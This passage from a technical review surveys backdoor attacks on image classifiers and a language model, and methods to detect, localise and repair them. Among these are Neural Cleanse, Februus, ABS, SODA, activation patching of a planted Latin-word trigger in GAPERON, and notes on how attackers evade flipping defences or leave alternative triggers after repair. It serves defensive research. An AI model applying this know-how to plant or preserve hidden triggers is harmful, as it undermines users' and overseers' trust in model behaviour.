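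The defender then pastes the region into 100 clean pictures and counts how many take on the suspicious picture's label. A large region can change labels just by covering the animals, so she repeats the test with random noise in a region of the same shape and records the network's average confidence. If confidence stays high, the region is too small to hide much. Triggers tend to score high on both measures. Regions from clean pictures usually change few labels, or are so large that the noise lowers the network's confidence. SentiNet fits a curve around the scores of clean pictures and treats any region that scores far beyond it as an attack, so it needs no examples of attacks.

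In a face-recognition network with a backdoor, the trigger produced the target label for 368 of 400 faces, and SentiNet caught 365 of those. It did less well on Gu and colleagues' road-sign detector, where the trigger was a yellow flower, catching 114 of 134 successful attacks and wrongly rejecting 19 of 145 clean signs. Chou and colleagues attribute the difference to the detector's coarser heatmaps, which probably let unrelated parts of the sign into the region.

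The noise control shows that the region's content matters and not just its size, but it doesn't show that poisoning is the reason. SentiNet also caught 333 of 338 successful attacks on an unpoisoned network. These attacks used an adversarial patch, a pattern that an attacker computes to make an ordinary network classify an image as "toaster". SentiNet therefore can't replace the control that uses an unpoisoned network.

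### The same trigger in a different place

The square's position also matters. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a black-and-grey square, three pixels wide, in the bottom right corner. When they moved the square by two or three pixels at test time, the attack success rate fell from 100% to below 50%. Darkening the grey pixels also sharply reduced the success rate, but brightening them made no difference.

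In these networks, the cause of the label is something more like a bright enough square in a particular corner, so "the square causes the label" is too loose a description. An experimenter who pasted the square into the opposite corner would probably conclude, wrongly, that it was not the trigger.

This sensitivity also allows a necessity test that doesn't require filling in a removed region. Mirroring the picture moves the square to the other corner, but a picture of a cat still shows a cat. On a VGG-19 network, mirroring cut the attack success rate from 100% to 1.1% for BadNets and to 0.9% for Blend, while clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The test works less well for digits and road signs, because mirroring can change their meaning or make them meaningless.

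Mirroring the images had almost no effect on a clean-label attack, which succeeded 95.6% of the time before and 95.7% after. This would be expected if the trigger looks much the same when mirrored. Shrinking the images and padding the edges reduced the attack's success rate to 3.7%, but also lowered clean accuracy by about four points.

A trigger's dependence on position comes from training, so an attacker can remove it. If the attacker randomly flips and shrinks the poisoned pictures before training, the network learns to respond to the trigger even when a picture is flipped or shrunk. Li and colleagues report that such attacks evade the defences that flip or shrink the input.

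### Removing a region

*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) automates the necessity test. It also starts from a Grad-CAM heatmap for the predicted label, but it cuts the region out of the suspicious picture instead of pasting it elsewhere. It fills the hole with a box of neutral colour, which a generative network then replaces with plausible content, a step known as inpainting. Doan and colleagues trained this network on unlabelled clean pictures with boxes at random places, against two critic networks trained to detect its inpainting, one from the whole picture and the other from only the filled part.

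Februus was tested on four datasets with stickers, a Post-it note, a flag badge and a facial tattoo as triggers. Without Februus, every attack in the table succeeded 100% of the time.

| Dataset | Accuracy on clean pictures, no defence | Attack success after Februus | Label recovery after Februus |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.79% | 0.25% | 90.08% |
| German traffic signs | 96.78% | 0.00% | 96.64% |
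| Belgian traffic signs | 97.04% | 0.12% | 96.98% |
| Faces | 91.86% | 0.00% | 91.78% |

The region was necessary for the target label in almost every picture. After it was removed, the networks gave the true label about as often as for clean pictures.

Februus cuts the most influential region out of every picture, including clean ones. Accuracy on clean pictures barely changed, with the largest drop on the German signs, from 96.78% to 95.13%. A label based on content features apparently survives the loss of its strongest region, while the target label does not. The contrast is partly by design, because Doan and colleagues chose how much to cut so that accuracy on held-out clean pictures would fall by less than 2%.

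Februus was less effective against a trigger whose effect also depends on the image's content. This trigger was meant to work on only 50 of the 170 people in the face dataset. Februus reduced its success rate on them from 97.95% to 15.24%, and the network gave the correct label for 83.61%. Removing more of the image would have lowered the success rate further but also reduced accuracy.

### What goes in the gap

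An experimenter can't remove a region of the input without replacing it, and the replacement also affects the output. Doan and colleagues found that removing regions without restoring them lowered accuracy by as much as 10%. If covering the patch on a turtle image with a grey box changes the classifier's label to "frog", the box itself may have caused the new label. An experimenter can check this only with the clean original, by putting the same box on it.

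Inpainting makes the picture look natural again by adding content that was never in the photograph. If the generative network paints a bit of flipper into the corner, the answer "turtle" rests partly on that flipper. This hardly matters when the trigger is a small sticker. When Doan and colleagues enlarged the Post-it note to cover a quarter of a traffic sign, Februus still held the attack success rate to 1.93%, so the network rarely gave the target label, but it classified only 80.61% of the signs correctly.

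They suggest improving the inpainting by training it to maximize the classifier's accuracy on the filled pictures. This would probably improve the defence but make the experiment less informative. The filling would then contain whatever pushes the classifier towards the right answer, so a recovered label would be weaker evidence about the content that was already there.

Triggers that cover the whole picture leave no region to cut out. For some of them, the experimenter can reverse the attack if she knows its details. With Blend, she can subtract the overlay k, at strength α, from the triggered picture x′ and rescale the rest. Apart from rounding, the original picture is

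$$x = \frac{x' - \alpha k}{1 - \alpha}$$

A defender who doesn't know k cannot do this. WaNet's warp is harder to remove, even for the attacker, because reversing it means recalculating the image's pixels a second time, which may leave new traces that the network responds to.

### The smallest part that preserves the output

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image*, take a different approach, which also works on whole-image triggers. Their method, Cognitive Distillation, looks for the smallest part of a picture that gives the same output as the whole. It finds a mask m, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, by solving

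$$\min_m \; \lVert f(x) - f(x_m) \rVert_1 + \alpha \lVert m \rVert_1 + \beta\, TV(m), \qquad x_m = m \odot x + (1 - m) \odot \delta$$

Here f(x) is the network's output for the picture, and x_m is the picture with everything outside the mask replaced by a colour δ. The first term penalizes any change in the output, the second penalizes large masks, and the third, total variation, penalizes ragged ones. The method draws a new random δ at every step. If δ were always black, replacing a black pixel would not change the picture, so the search could not show whether that pixel matters.

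The mask was large and covered the main object for clean pictures, but small for triggered pictures from eleven attacks on CIFAR-10. It was small even for the eight attacks whose triggers span the whole picture, including Blend and WaNet. The masks for these eight attacks picked out faint, scattered pixels, mostly away from the object. Huang and colleagues use this difference to detect triggered pictures. They report that an attacker can partly evade detection, but only by making the attack less successful or less stealthy.

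They also retrained networks with smaller triggers. In each poisoned example, they kept the trigger only inside the mask, which covered about 40% of the picture for the eight attacks, and restored the clean pixels elsewhere. When tested with the full trigger, the attacks worked nearly as well as before, and WaNet and two others worked slightly better. The reduced trigger is therefore enough to plant the backdoor. They didn't test whether it is also enough to activate a backdoor planted with the full trigger, which would require showing the reduced trigger to the original network.

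The small masks provide some evidence about override, because the first term compares whole outputs, not just winning labels. In the toy classifiers, the patched cat scored 10 for "ship", 6 for "cat" and 2 for "dog" when the trigger was additive. If the filling adds nothing to the scores, hiding the cat changes them to 9, 0 and 0. The total change is 9 points, so the mask must include some of the cat to preserve the output. With the gated trigger, the scores are 9, 0 and 0 whether or not the cat is visible, so a mask around the trigger is enough.

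We should therefore expect small masks on triggered pictures if the trigger suppresses the content's effect on the output, but small masks don't prove that it does. With a large enough α, the search favors a smaller mask even if the output changes somewhat, and fractional mask values can leave a faint cat in the picture.

### The smallest pattern that works on every picture

Neural Cleanse needs no triggered picture at all. Wang and colleagues take each label in turn and search for the smallest patch that would send every clean picture to it. The search adjusts a pattern Δ and a mask m together:

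$$\min_{m,\Delta} \; \sum_x \ell\big(y_t,\; f((1 - m) \odot x + m \odot \Delta)\big) + \lambda \lvert m \rvert$$

where y_t is the label under suspicion and ℓ is the classification loss. The mask's total, |m|, is roughly the number of pixels the patch replaces. Wang and colleagues adjust λ as they go so that the patch works on more than 99% of the clean pictures.

This search finds a patch for every label, whether or not the network has a backdoor. If the network has enough of the picture to work with, some pattern will produce "frog" on almost anything. The existence of a sufficient patch is therefore no sign of an attack, but an unusually small one is. Neural Cleanse measures this with an anomaly index, the distance of a label's mask size from the median, divided by 1.4826 times the median of all such distances. (The constant makes the result comparable to a number of standard deviations.)

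Suppose five labels need masks of 16, 70, 80, 95 and 100 pixels. The median is 80. The distances from it are 64, 10, 0, 15 and 20, and their median is 15. The first label's index is 64 / (1.4826 × 15), or about 2.9. Wang and colleagues treat a label as infected if its mask is small and its index exceeds 2.

All six backdoored networks had an index above 3, and the matching clean networks were all below 2. The method identified the correct label each time, though on a face dataset with 1,283 people it also wrongly flagged 23 other labels.

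On the four networks with BadNets backdoors, the patch that Neural Cleanse recovered appeared in the same place as the attacker's and looked roughly like it, but was usually smaller. On one face dataset, the attacker's square covered 576 pixels, and the recovered patch amounted to 171. Two networks had a different kind of backdoor, called Trojan Attack, in which the attacker designs the trigger to excite chosen neurons strongly. On these networks, the recovered patches were in another part of the picture and looked nothing like the originals. The original triggers covered about 3,500 pixels, and the recovered patches came to 311 and 574. Each recovered patch still produced the target label at least 97.5% of the time.

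### Patterns that the attacker never used

These two networks show that the pattern an attacker used need not be the only one that works, or even the most efficient. A common way to repair a network is to fine-tune it until the known trigger stops producing the target label, but other patterns might still produce that label.

In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) averaged a network's internal features over triggered pictures and subtracted the average over clean ones to get what they call the backdoor direction. They then altered the pixels of each clean picture, within a limit, to raise the target label's score and push the picture's features in that direction. They call the results alternative triggers.

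On CIFAR-10, they repaired networks with two published methods, BAN and NAD, and tried both kinds of trigger again. The ranges cover four attacks.

| Repair method | Original trigger's success | Alternative triggers' success |
|---|---|---|
| BAN | 9–21% | 74–87% |
| NAD | 8–10% | 63–85% |

They also fine-tuned networks on correctly labeled pictures containing the trigger. For three of the four attacks, this reduced the original trigger's success rate to close to chance, but alternative triggers often remained highly effective.

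It is less clear that the alternative triggers use the backdoor. Small, deliberate changes to the pixels can push most networks towards any label, with or without poisoned training. Like these adversarial examples, each alternative trigger is made for a single picture. Abad and colleagues recognize the problem and rely on the backdoor direction to tell the two apart. But when they added that direction to the features of clean pictures, the target label's average probability rose from about 7% to nearly 100%. Features that move towards the target label for any reason may well move partly along the same direction.

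A better control would be to run the same search on networks without a backdoor, or towards a label the attacker did not choose. They report neither, though they do show that the original triggers fail on clean networks. They also found that in a CIFAR-10 network with a WaNet backdoor, the real trigger worked on 60% of pictures and the alternative triggers worked on all of them, which makes the adversarial explanation more plausible.

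Abad and colleagues write that a single alternative trigger effective across many inputs and models would be the strongest evidence. Neural Cleanse partly meets this standard with the Trojan Attack networks, where one recovered patch works on nearly all pictures given to a particular network and is far smaller than the patches for most other labels. The newer experiments lack this comparison with other labels as a control. A defender who reduces the known trigger's success rate to chance has shown that this trigger no longer works, but not whether other triggers still do.

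### Whether heatmaps show the cause

SentiNet and Februus both depend on Grad-CAM finding the trigger. With an ordinary photograph, nobody knows which pixels a network used, so it is hard to check a heatmap. Planted triggers seem to solve this, because the experimenter knows where the trigger is and what it does. Lin, Lee and Celik use backdoors this way to evaluate explanation methods in *What Do You See?* (2020).

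Februus provides good evidence that, for patches, Grad-CAM usually finds something causal. When Doan and colleagues removed the highlighted region, the target label disappeared almost every time. They also trained networks to keep triggers out of the heatmap. As they increased the pressure to hide them, accuracy and attack success both fell, and the networks' average confidence dropped below 20%. Chou and colleagues similarly found that adversarial patches worked less often the more they were altered to shrink the heatmap.

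But a heatmap alone can't establish what caused a label, because a highlighted region is not always a cause. One of SentiNet's heatmaps for a triggered face covered the face as well as the patch, which is why the method subtracts the heatmaps of other labels. Chou and colleagues could also make Grad-CAM reproduce a heatmap of their choice by adding noise to a whole picture. Noise confined to a small area changed the heatmap only near that area, so this method is of little use to someone who can only put a sticker on a sign.

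The planted trigger is also an inexact standard for judging heatmaps. If the recovered patch of 171 pixels works as well as the attacker's 576-pixel square, a heatmap that marks only part of the square may correctly show what the network responds to, but comparing it with the full square would count it as partly wrong. A fairer test is to remove the pixels the heatmap marks and see whether the label changes, though this again raises the problem of what to replace them with.

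### Questions about features

All of these tests change pixels, but override is a claim about features. If we ask what the network would have answered had the animal been a horse, we are asking about a picture that doesn't exist, and many different pictures would fit that description.

Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim (2025), in *From Black-box to Causal-box*, work out when such questions have an answer. They call a class of models causally interpretable for a given question if any two models in the class that match on all the observed data also give the same answer. They prove that the class of all classifiers that take raw pixels as input does not meet this condition, whatever feature the question is about.

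Their example is a classifier that rates faces as attractive or not. One version responds to the smile, and another responds to an unlabelled factor that always accompanies a smile in the data. The two give the same prediction for every photograph. If a smiling person had not smiled, the first version's prediction would have changed but the second's would not. No amount of observed data can show which version we have.

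Models that predict from a list of labelled features can do better. If W is the set of features the question changes and T is the set the model uses, the condition is

$$T \subseteq W \cup ND(W)$$

where ND(W) means the features that W does not affect. The model may use the changed features themselves, but nothing further down the causal chain from them.

Hwang and colleagues tested this on pictures of coloured digits, some with a bar across the top, where the digit influences whether the bar appears. The most accurate model used the digit, the colour and the bar. But the data gave wrong estimates of how its predictions would change if the digit were different, because changing the digit would also have affected whether the bar appeared. The estimates were right for a less accurate model that used only the digit and the colour.

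These results concern what someone can infer from observed data. An experimenter who can build the altered picture and run the network on it can learn more. "The same picture with the patch" specifies every pixel, so it has one answer. "The same picture without the patch" also has one answer if she kept the original. "The same picture with a horse instead of a turtle" doesn't specify which horse, so even she can't get a single answer and can at best try many different horses.

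## Intervening on hidden neurons to trace the trigger's effect

Someone who has a network's weights can run the patched turtle image through the first layers, overwrite the value of one hidden neuron, and let the remaining layers finish the calculation. This lets them see how the trigger affects the scores that the shell and flippers would have produced. They can't learn this from the label alone, because it is "dog" whether or not the trigger changes those scores.

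### The network as a causal graph

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that computes it from its direct causes. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, treat a trained network as such a model. The variables are the neurons, the arrows of the causal graph run from each layer to the next, and the equations are the ones the network already uses. The experimenter therefore knows the graph and the equations exactly, whereas researchers in medicine have to guess the graph and estimate the equations. Overwriting the value of a neuron h with v is the intervention do(h = v).

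For a treatment that is either on or off, the average causal effect is the difference between two expected outcomes:

$$ACE = E[y \mid do(x = 1)] - E[y \mid do(x = 0)]$$

A neuron can take many values, so the experimenter must choose which two to compare. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) defines the effect for input neurons and suggests that an ideal baseline would lie on the decision boundary, where the network favours no label. For a hidden neuron that detects a trigger, the obvious choice is to compare its typical values with and without the trigger.

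Suppose the toy classifiers from earlier each have one such neuron, with a value of 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it is absent. On the cat photograph, where the content gives "cat" 6 points, "dog" 2 and "ship" 1, switching the neuron on changes the scores as follows:

| Label | Additive classifier | Gated classifier |
|---|---|---|
| ship | +9 | +8 |
| cat | 0 | −6 |
| dog | 0 | −2 |

The effect on "ship" is nearly the same in both classifiers, but the effects on the other labels differ. The experimenter has to compare scores rather than probabilities, because the probability of "cat" falls in both classifiers as that of "ship" rises.

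Averaging over pictures can completely hide an effect. In an all-to-all attack, the trigger neuron might raise the score for "4" by 9 points on pictures of a 3 and lower it by 9 on pictures of a 4. The average effect over equal numbers of both is zero, even though the neuron changes every label.

### Stimulating one neuron at a time

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, search for backdoors by applying this kind of intervention to individual neurons. The name stands for Artificial Brain Stimulation, after a nineteenth-century technique of applying electric currents to the brain and observing the response. Their method needs the network and as little as one clean picture per label. In the notation used here, it sets a neuron h to a series of values v and records each label's score for each picture x:

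$$s_k(x \mid do(h = v))$$

A neuron is suspect if some value of v substantially raises one label's score regardless of what the picture shows. Liu and colleagues add that the neuron may also suppress the other labels, as the gated classifier's neuron would, but they don't require this.

Finding a suspect neuron does not show that a trigger overrides the content. Any neuron that favours one label can dominate the output if its value is high enough, and perhaps no picture ever produces such a value. For example, setting the additive classifier's trigger neuron to 2 instead of 1 adds 18 points to "ship", which beats even a picture that scores 12 for "cat". With the real trigger, which sets the neuron to 1, "cat" would win.

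Ordinary neurons can also look suspect if they represent a strong, distinctive feature of one class, such as an aeroplane's wings. ABS therefore has a second stage, which searches for an input pattern that activates the suspect neuron. It reports a backdoor only if adding the pattern to pictures of other classes consistently makes the classifier give them the suspect label. This stage also addresses the problem of unnatural values, because it shows that some input can produce the activation and that the label then changes.

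Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean networks, covering seven architectures and six datasets. With one image per label, it detected over 90% of the backdoored networks in most settings. They also ran Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 networks whose triggers covered 6% of the image. Neural Cleanse detected about 67% of them with all 50,000 training images, but only 20% with one image per label.

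ABS assumes that exciting a single neuron is enough to raise the target label. Suppose instead that three neurons each carry 3 of the additive trigger's 9 points. Exciting one of them on a clean cat image raises the "ship" score from 1 to 4, still below the "cat" score of 6. Switching one off when the trigger is present lowers "ship" from 10 to 7, which is still the highest score. An experimenter who watches only the label would conclude that none of the three matters, although together they carry the trigger's whole effect. Measuring the change in scores would reveal each neuron's contribution, but if the trigger were spread over 300 neurons, each would have only a tiny effect.

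Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They write that stimulating groups of neurons would take little extra programming but would make the search much larger. A layer of 1,000 neurons contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three.

### Neurons shared by the trigger and the target class

Sikka, Sur and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions*, stimulate neurons in groups but avoid trying every combination by ranking them first. ("Trojaned" is another word for backdoored.) For each neuron z in the last hidden layer and each label k, they compute

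$$\alpha_k^z = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}} Attr(f(x), k, z)$$

where 𝒳 is a small set of clean pictures and Attr is an estimate, based on gradients, of how much the neuron contributes to label k. The attributions are "counterfactual" because k is a label the network did not choose. For example, the method might take a clean turtle that the network labels correctly and ask which neurons contribute most to "dog".

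The method looks for a trigger's neurons in pictures without a trigger, so it depends on the same neurons responding both to the trigger and to ordinary features of real classes. Sikka and colleagues call these "ghost neurons" and show heatmaps for one that responds to the trigger and also to other parts of the pictures.

They then set the highest-ranked neurons to twice the largest activation found anywhere in the layer, starting with a few and adding more, and measure how fast accuracy on clean pictures falls. Accuracy falls steeply in a backdoored network and more gradually in a clean one. They repeat this for every label and pass the accuracy curves to a second, smaller network that they trained on other backdoored and clean networks to tell the two apart.

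The table gives the AUROC for telling backdoored networks from clean ones. The three rounds come from TrojAI, a US government project that publishes networks for such tests. Cassandra is a rival method based on adversarial patterns.

| Test networks | Sikka and colleagues | Neural Cleanse | Cassandra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 810 digit classifiers | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 traffic-sign classifiers (Round 1) | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
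| 1,104 traffic-sign classifiers (Round 2) | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| 1,008 traffic-sign classifiers (Round 3) | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.71 |

The method's clear advantage over Cassandra is in Round 2, which has 23 architectures and includes photographic filters as triggers. In that round, one version of the method had an AUROC of 0.83 for coloured polygons and 0.65 for filters. Sikka and colleagues suggest that a filter's effect is harder to trace to particular neurons because it changes the whole picture.

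The number of classes the trigger works on mattered even more. The AUROC was 0.95 when the trigger worked on every class, 0.63 for two classes, and 0.55 for one. Sikka and colleagues say that the trigger's route through the network becomes more visible as the attacker poisons more classes. In other words, a one-class trigger acts jointly with the image's content. If it works only on stop signs, exciting its neurons on a picture of another sign won't necessarily change the label.

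The stimulus is extreme: a neuron that normally stays below 1 might be set to 20 because another neuron in the layer once reached 10, and there may be no picture that puts the layer in that state. Running the same test on clean networks is a good control, and the difference between the curves does come from the poisoning. But the steep curve shows how the network behaves when an activation is forced, and the trigger may change labels differently in practice.

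### Repairing the responsible neurons

If certain neurons carry the backdoor, changing their weights should remove it. Sun and colleagues do this with CARE (causality-based repair). It starts with a trained network and a property that the network violates, such as an attack success rate below a chosen threshold. CARE computes the average causal effect of every hidden neuron, using the formula above, and selects the top 10%. A particle swarm then searches for new weights for those neurons by keeping many candidate settings and moving each towards the best found so far. CARE returns the repaired network if it has the property and its accuracy hasn't dropped too far.

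Sun and colleagues report that CARE reduced attack success from over 98% to below 1%. This is strong evidence that the selected neurons matter, but it doesn't show that they alone carry the trigger's effect. In the example with three neurons, if the search finds only two of them and sets their contribution to zero, "ship" gets 4 points against the cat's 6. The attack fails, although a third of the trigger's effect remains. The trigger would still work on a fainter cat that scored below 4. The search could also produce the same scores by leaving the first two neurons alone and making the third subtract 3 points instead of adding them. This would add a mechanism that opposes the backdoor but leave the backdoor itself largely intact.

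A useful control would be to run the same search on a random 10% of neurons. If that also brought attack success below 1%, the causal ranking would have contributed little to the repair.

Sun and colleagues' measure of success is also limited because it relies on a trigger reverse-engineered from the network. That trigger may differ from the attacker's as much as some of the patches Neural Cleanse recovered did.

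### Neurons that clean pictures don't activate

Two years later, much the same team applied the idea to semantic backdoors in *Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation* (Sun, Sun et al., 2024). In these backdoors, the attacker only relabels pictures that share a natural feature, for example labeling green cars as frogs. The method, SODA, requires the model's weights and a small clean dataset, which was 5% of the training set in the experiments and doesn't have to include any green cars.

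This creates a difficulty for the usual average causal effect. If a neuron responds to the combination of green and wheels, ordinary pictures may leave it at zero. A test that uses only the values seen in those pictures would then miss it. SODA instead measures

$$CA = \big|\,E[y_c] - E[y_c \mid do(x = x')]\,\big|, \qquad x' = ax + b$$

where x is the neuron's value and y_c is the score for class c. With a = b = 1, as in their experiments, the method adds 1 to whatever the neuron's value was. The offset b ensures that even a silent neuron gets a push.

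Taking the absolute value is a problem for studying override, because it makes a neuron that raises "frog" by 3 indistinguishable from one that lowers it by 3. SODA normally analyses the last dense layer. If that layer feeds the class scores directly, adding 1 to a neuron changes each score by exactly the weight that connects them, whatever the picture. The causal attribution is then the size of that weight, which the defender could read without running the network.

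SODA finds the target label by listing the attributions of all the neurons for each class and correlating each list with the average list for the other classes. In a network trained to label an 8 on a blue background as a 3, the correlation was 0.45 for class 3 and between 0.60 and 0.74 for the other nine classes. Class 3 scores about 4.4 on the anomaly index that Neural Cleanse uses, and the next most unusual class scores about 1.5.

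SODA then looks for the class whose clean pictures produce an unusually high score for the target label. Here it correctly picked class 8, which scored 1.67, although class 5 was not far behind at 1.08. The index for class 8 is only about 1.6, below the usual cut-off of 2, so in this example the step amounts to picking the class with the highest score.

Sun and colleagues tested SODA on 21 networks and six datasets. It identified the right pair of classes for all 14 backdoored networks and flagged none of the seven clean ones. Neural Cleanse classified 13 of the 14 backdoored networks as clean and identified the wrong label for the other, probably because it searches for small patches and a natural feature has no fixed size.

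They also checked whether the intervention finds the right neurons. Across the 14 backdoored networks, it picked out 90.3% of "guilty" neurons, which were unusually active only on triggered pictures, and 26.7% of "benign" ones, which were unusually active only on clean pictures. Because these groups are defined by activity, the agreement is encouraging but doesn't confirm that the guilty neurons cause anything. A neuron can be active whenever a green car appears and have no effect on the label.

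For the repair, SODA takes clean pictures of the victim class and alters them until the network gives the target label. It then retrains only the weights on paths through the selected neurons, so that the network gives the altered pictures their original label. Attack success fell from an average of 97.2% to 0% on all 14 networks, and accuracy fell by about two percentage points. (They measured attack success, not label recovery.)

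The attack success rates of zero may come from tests on very few pictures. In the results for competing repairs, every change in attack success on the green-car networks is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests the test used only about seven green cars. If the true success rate after a repair were 10%, a test on seven pictures would still show zero almost half the time.

SODA's results at different layers again show how single-neuron tests can miss a distributed effect. On two backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, SODA found both backdoors when it analyzed the last layer or another deep layer, one when it analyzed a middle layer, and neither when it analyzed a shallow layer, which took almost ten hours. Sun and colleagues believe that the early layers capture low-level features with less influence on the output. But information about a green car must still pass through those layers in some form,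 and it is probably spread over too many neurons for changing any one of them to reveal it.

### A trigger in a language model

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examines how a trigger's effect moves through the GAPERON language models, which have 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The developers planted a harmless backdoor in each model during its original training. Three particular Latin words make the model switch from English to French or German.

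Lasnier and colleagues used activation patching, which copies a hidden activation from one run of the network into another. One run had an English passage followed by the real trigger. The other had the same passage followed by a fake trigger, three different Latin words with the same number of tokens (the pieces into which a model divides text). For each component l, they measured

$$\Delta_l = \log p(y \mid \text{fake},\, a^{(l)} \leftarrow \text{real}) - \log p(y \mid \text{fake})$$

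where a^(l) is the component's activation and y is the first token of the passage's continuation in French or German. If Δ is large, the copied activation is enough to make the foreign continuation more likely even though the model has read the fake trigger. The values copied usually come from a real input, so patching avoids most of the problem with forced activations.

Copying whole layers at the positions of the trigger words showed that the model forms its representation of the trigger between 7.5% and 25% of the way through its layers, so most of the layers come after recognition is complete.

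Lasnier and colleagues next studied attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. They listed the ten heads with the largest effects for the trigger, then made a second list for natural language, without any trigger, by comparing passages in French or German with the same passages in English. The overlap, measured as the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across the two lists, was between 0.18 and 0.43, which means that three to six of the ten heads were the same. They would expect an overlap of less than 0.01 by chance.

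They conclude that the triggers co-opt existing language components and do not form new circuits. The results support the first claim well but don't fully support the second, because four to seven of the ten trigger heads were not on the language list, and something in the early layers must recognize three arbitrary Latin words.

For German, removing the shared heads made the continuation harder for the model to predict, with or without the trigger, so the heads matter in both cases. For French, removing them had no significant effect in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to the amount of French in the training data, which may have made French a default for these models.

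Some of this may also apply to image classifiers. Sikka and colleagues' ghost neurons show the same kind of sharing in networks with a quite different design, since they respond to both the trigger and real classes. A patch on a picture of a turtle might then work by exciting neurons that normally respond to ears and fur, so that the later layers process the picture as they would one of a real dog. That would explain how the score for "dog" rises, but not whether the score for "turtle" falls, so it would remain unclear whether the trigger is additive or gated.

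Other parts carry over less well. The Latin words change the language, but the passage still determines what the French text is about, since y comes from a translation of the passage's continuation. This is closer to switching between two tasks than to a trigger overriding content. The figure of 7.5–25% also depends on a large model with many layers and a trigger at a known place in the text, so there is no reason to look for a patch at the same relative depth in a small image network. Lasnier and colleagues say it is an open question whether harmful backdoors reuse existing circuits in this way.

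### When an effect depends on other components

Lasnier and colleagues copied activations from the real-trigger run into the fake-trigger run. They could also have patched in the other direction and measured how much of the French disappeared. One might naturally expect both directions to give the same ranking of heads.

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the two directions measure different things. Copying a component's activation into the run without the effect measures what the component does by itself. Removing it from the run with the effect measures that plus an interaction, which is how much the component's effect depends on the state of everything else:

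$$INT = Y(\text{both}) - Y(\text{component only}) - Y(\text{rest only}) + Y(\text{neither})$$

Here Y is the output when only the named parts take their values from the run with the effect. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) describes a total effect as the sum of a direct and an indirect effect. Under the paper's definitions of these two effects, their sum equals the total effect only when the interaction is zero.

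The interaction can be large. Vaidvanathan and colleagues studied a task in which GPT-2 small must complete a sentence with the right name. Copying in the activation of one important head raised the right name's lead over the wrong one by 2.575 points, while removing it lowered the lead by only 0.294. The head ranked first among the model's 144 heads on the first measure but twelfth on the second, and several backup heads fell much further in rank. The but-for test fails for a similar reason in the example of Suzy's rock.

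The other direction instead misses heads whose contribution appears only when other components are also active. Lasnier and colleagues patched in this direction, so their lists may leave out such heads. They also copied in each head's average activation over many runs, to isolate what the runs had in common, but perhaps no single input produces that average.

Adding up individual effects doesn't solve the problem. Disabling 26 heads that earlier research had identified as responsible for the name task reduced the correct name's lead by 4.75 points. Disabling all 144 heads reduced it by only 3.68, because the other heads favour the wrong name once the 26 are disabled. CARE and SODA have the same problem, since they select neurons by their individual effects and then change them together.

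Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is small when the two runs have similar activations, and zero when the later layers respond linearly. The two directions gave almost identical rankings of heads when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural (a correlation of 0.996), but the correlation was as low as 0.15 for the name task in a larger GPT-2. The interaction can be large even when a triggered picture looks almost the same as its clean original. The similarity that matters is between activations, and an attacker trains the backdoor so that a small change in the picture makes a large change inside the network.

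For the question of override, however, the interaction is the most useful thing to measure. Take the score for "cat" in the toy classifiers, with the trigger neuron as the component and the cat's content as the rest:

| What is active | Additive: score for "cat" | Gated: score for "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Trigger neuron only | 0 | 0 |
| Content only | 6 | 6 |
| Both | 6 | 0 |
| Interaction | 0 | −6 |

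An additive trigger doesn't interact with the content, while a gated trigger has an interaction that exactly cancels the content's effect. This is the same two-by-two design, applied to hidden neurons and scores instead of pictures and labels, and it doesn't require an unusually clear picture of a cat. However, the experimenter must know which neurons carry the trigger and which carry the content. If the same neurons carry both, as Sikka and colleagues' results suggest they sometimes do, she can't switch one off and keep the other.

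### Estimating effects from gradients

Patching every component of a large model takes a great many runs, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients instead. If δ is the change in an activation and M is the output score, attribution patching replaces the true effect with a straight-line estimate:

$$M(a + \delta) - M(a) \approx \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every component. A gradient is the effect of a very small intervention, and *Neural Network Attributions* notes that researchers sometimes use it to approximate the average causal effect, so CARE's developers seem wrong to reject gradient methods as based on statistical correlation. The main problem with gradients is that a trigger makes a large change, and a network may respond quite differently to a large change than to a small one.

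Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the errors of attribution patching in language models with up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between about 7% and 69% of the range of true effects, depending on the model and the task. In one case, the gradient estimate of a head's effect was too small by a factor of 4.4, and the head ranked 27th instead of seventh. Most of the error came from how the later layers respond to the change, and the component's own curvature predicted almost none of it. Zhang and Wang propose a second-order correction, which usually helps, and a score for identifying unreliable estimates.

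Attribution patching could be especially inaccurate for a backdoor. Suppose a trigger neuron h adds 18 × max(0, h − 0.5) points to "ship", so it has no effect until h passes 0.5. With the trigger, h is 1 and adds 9 points. On a clean picture, h is 0 and the gradient is 0, so attribution patching gives an estimated effect of zero. Zhang and Wang's correction, applied once at the same point, would also be zero because the response is flat there. On the triggered picture, the gradient is 18, so the estimated effect of removing the trigger is 18 points, twice the true effect.

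Setting the neuron to 1 and running the network gives the right answer. This takes fairly little computation for an image classifier with a few thousand neurons in its last layers. SODA analysed the last layer of each of its 21 networks in under three minutes.

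## Whether the true class survives inside the network

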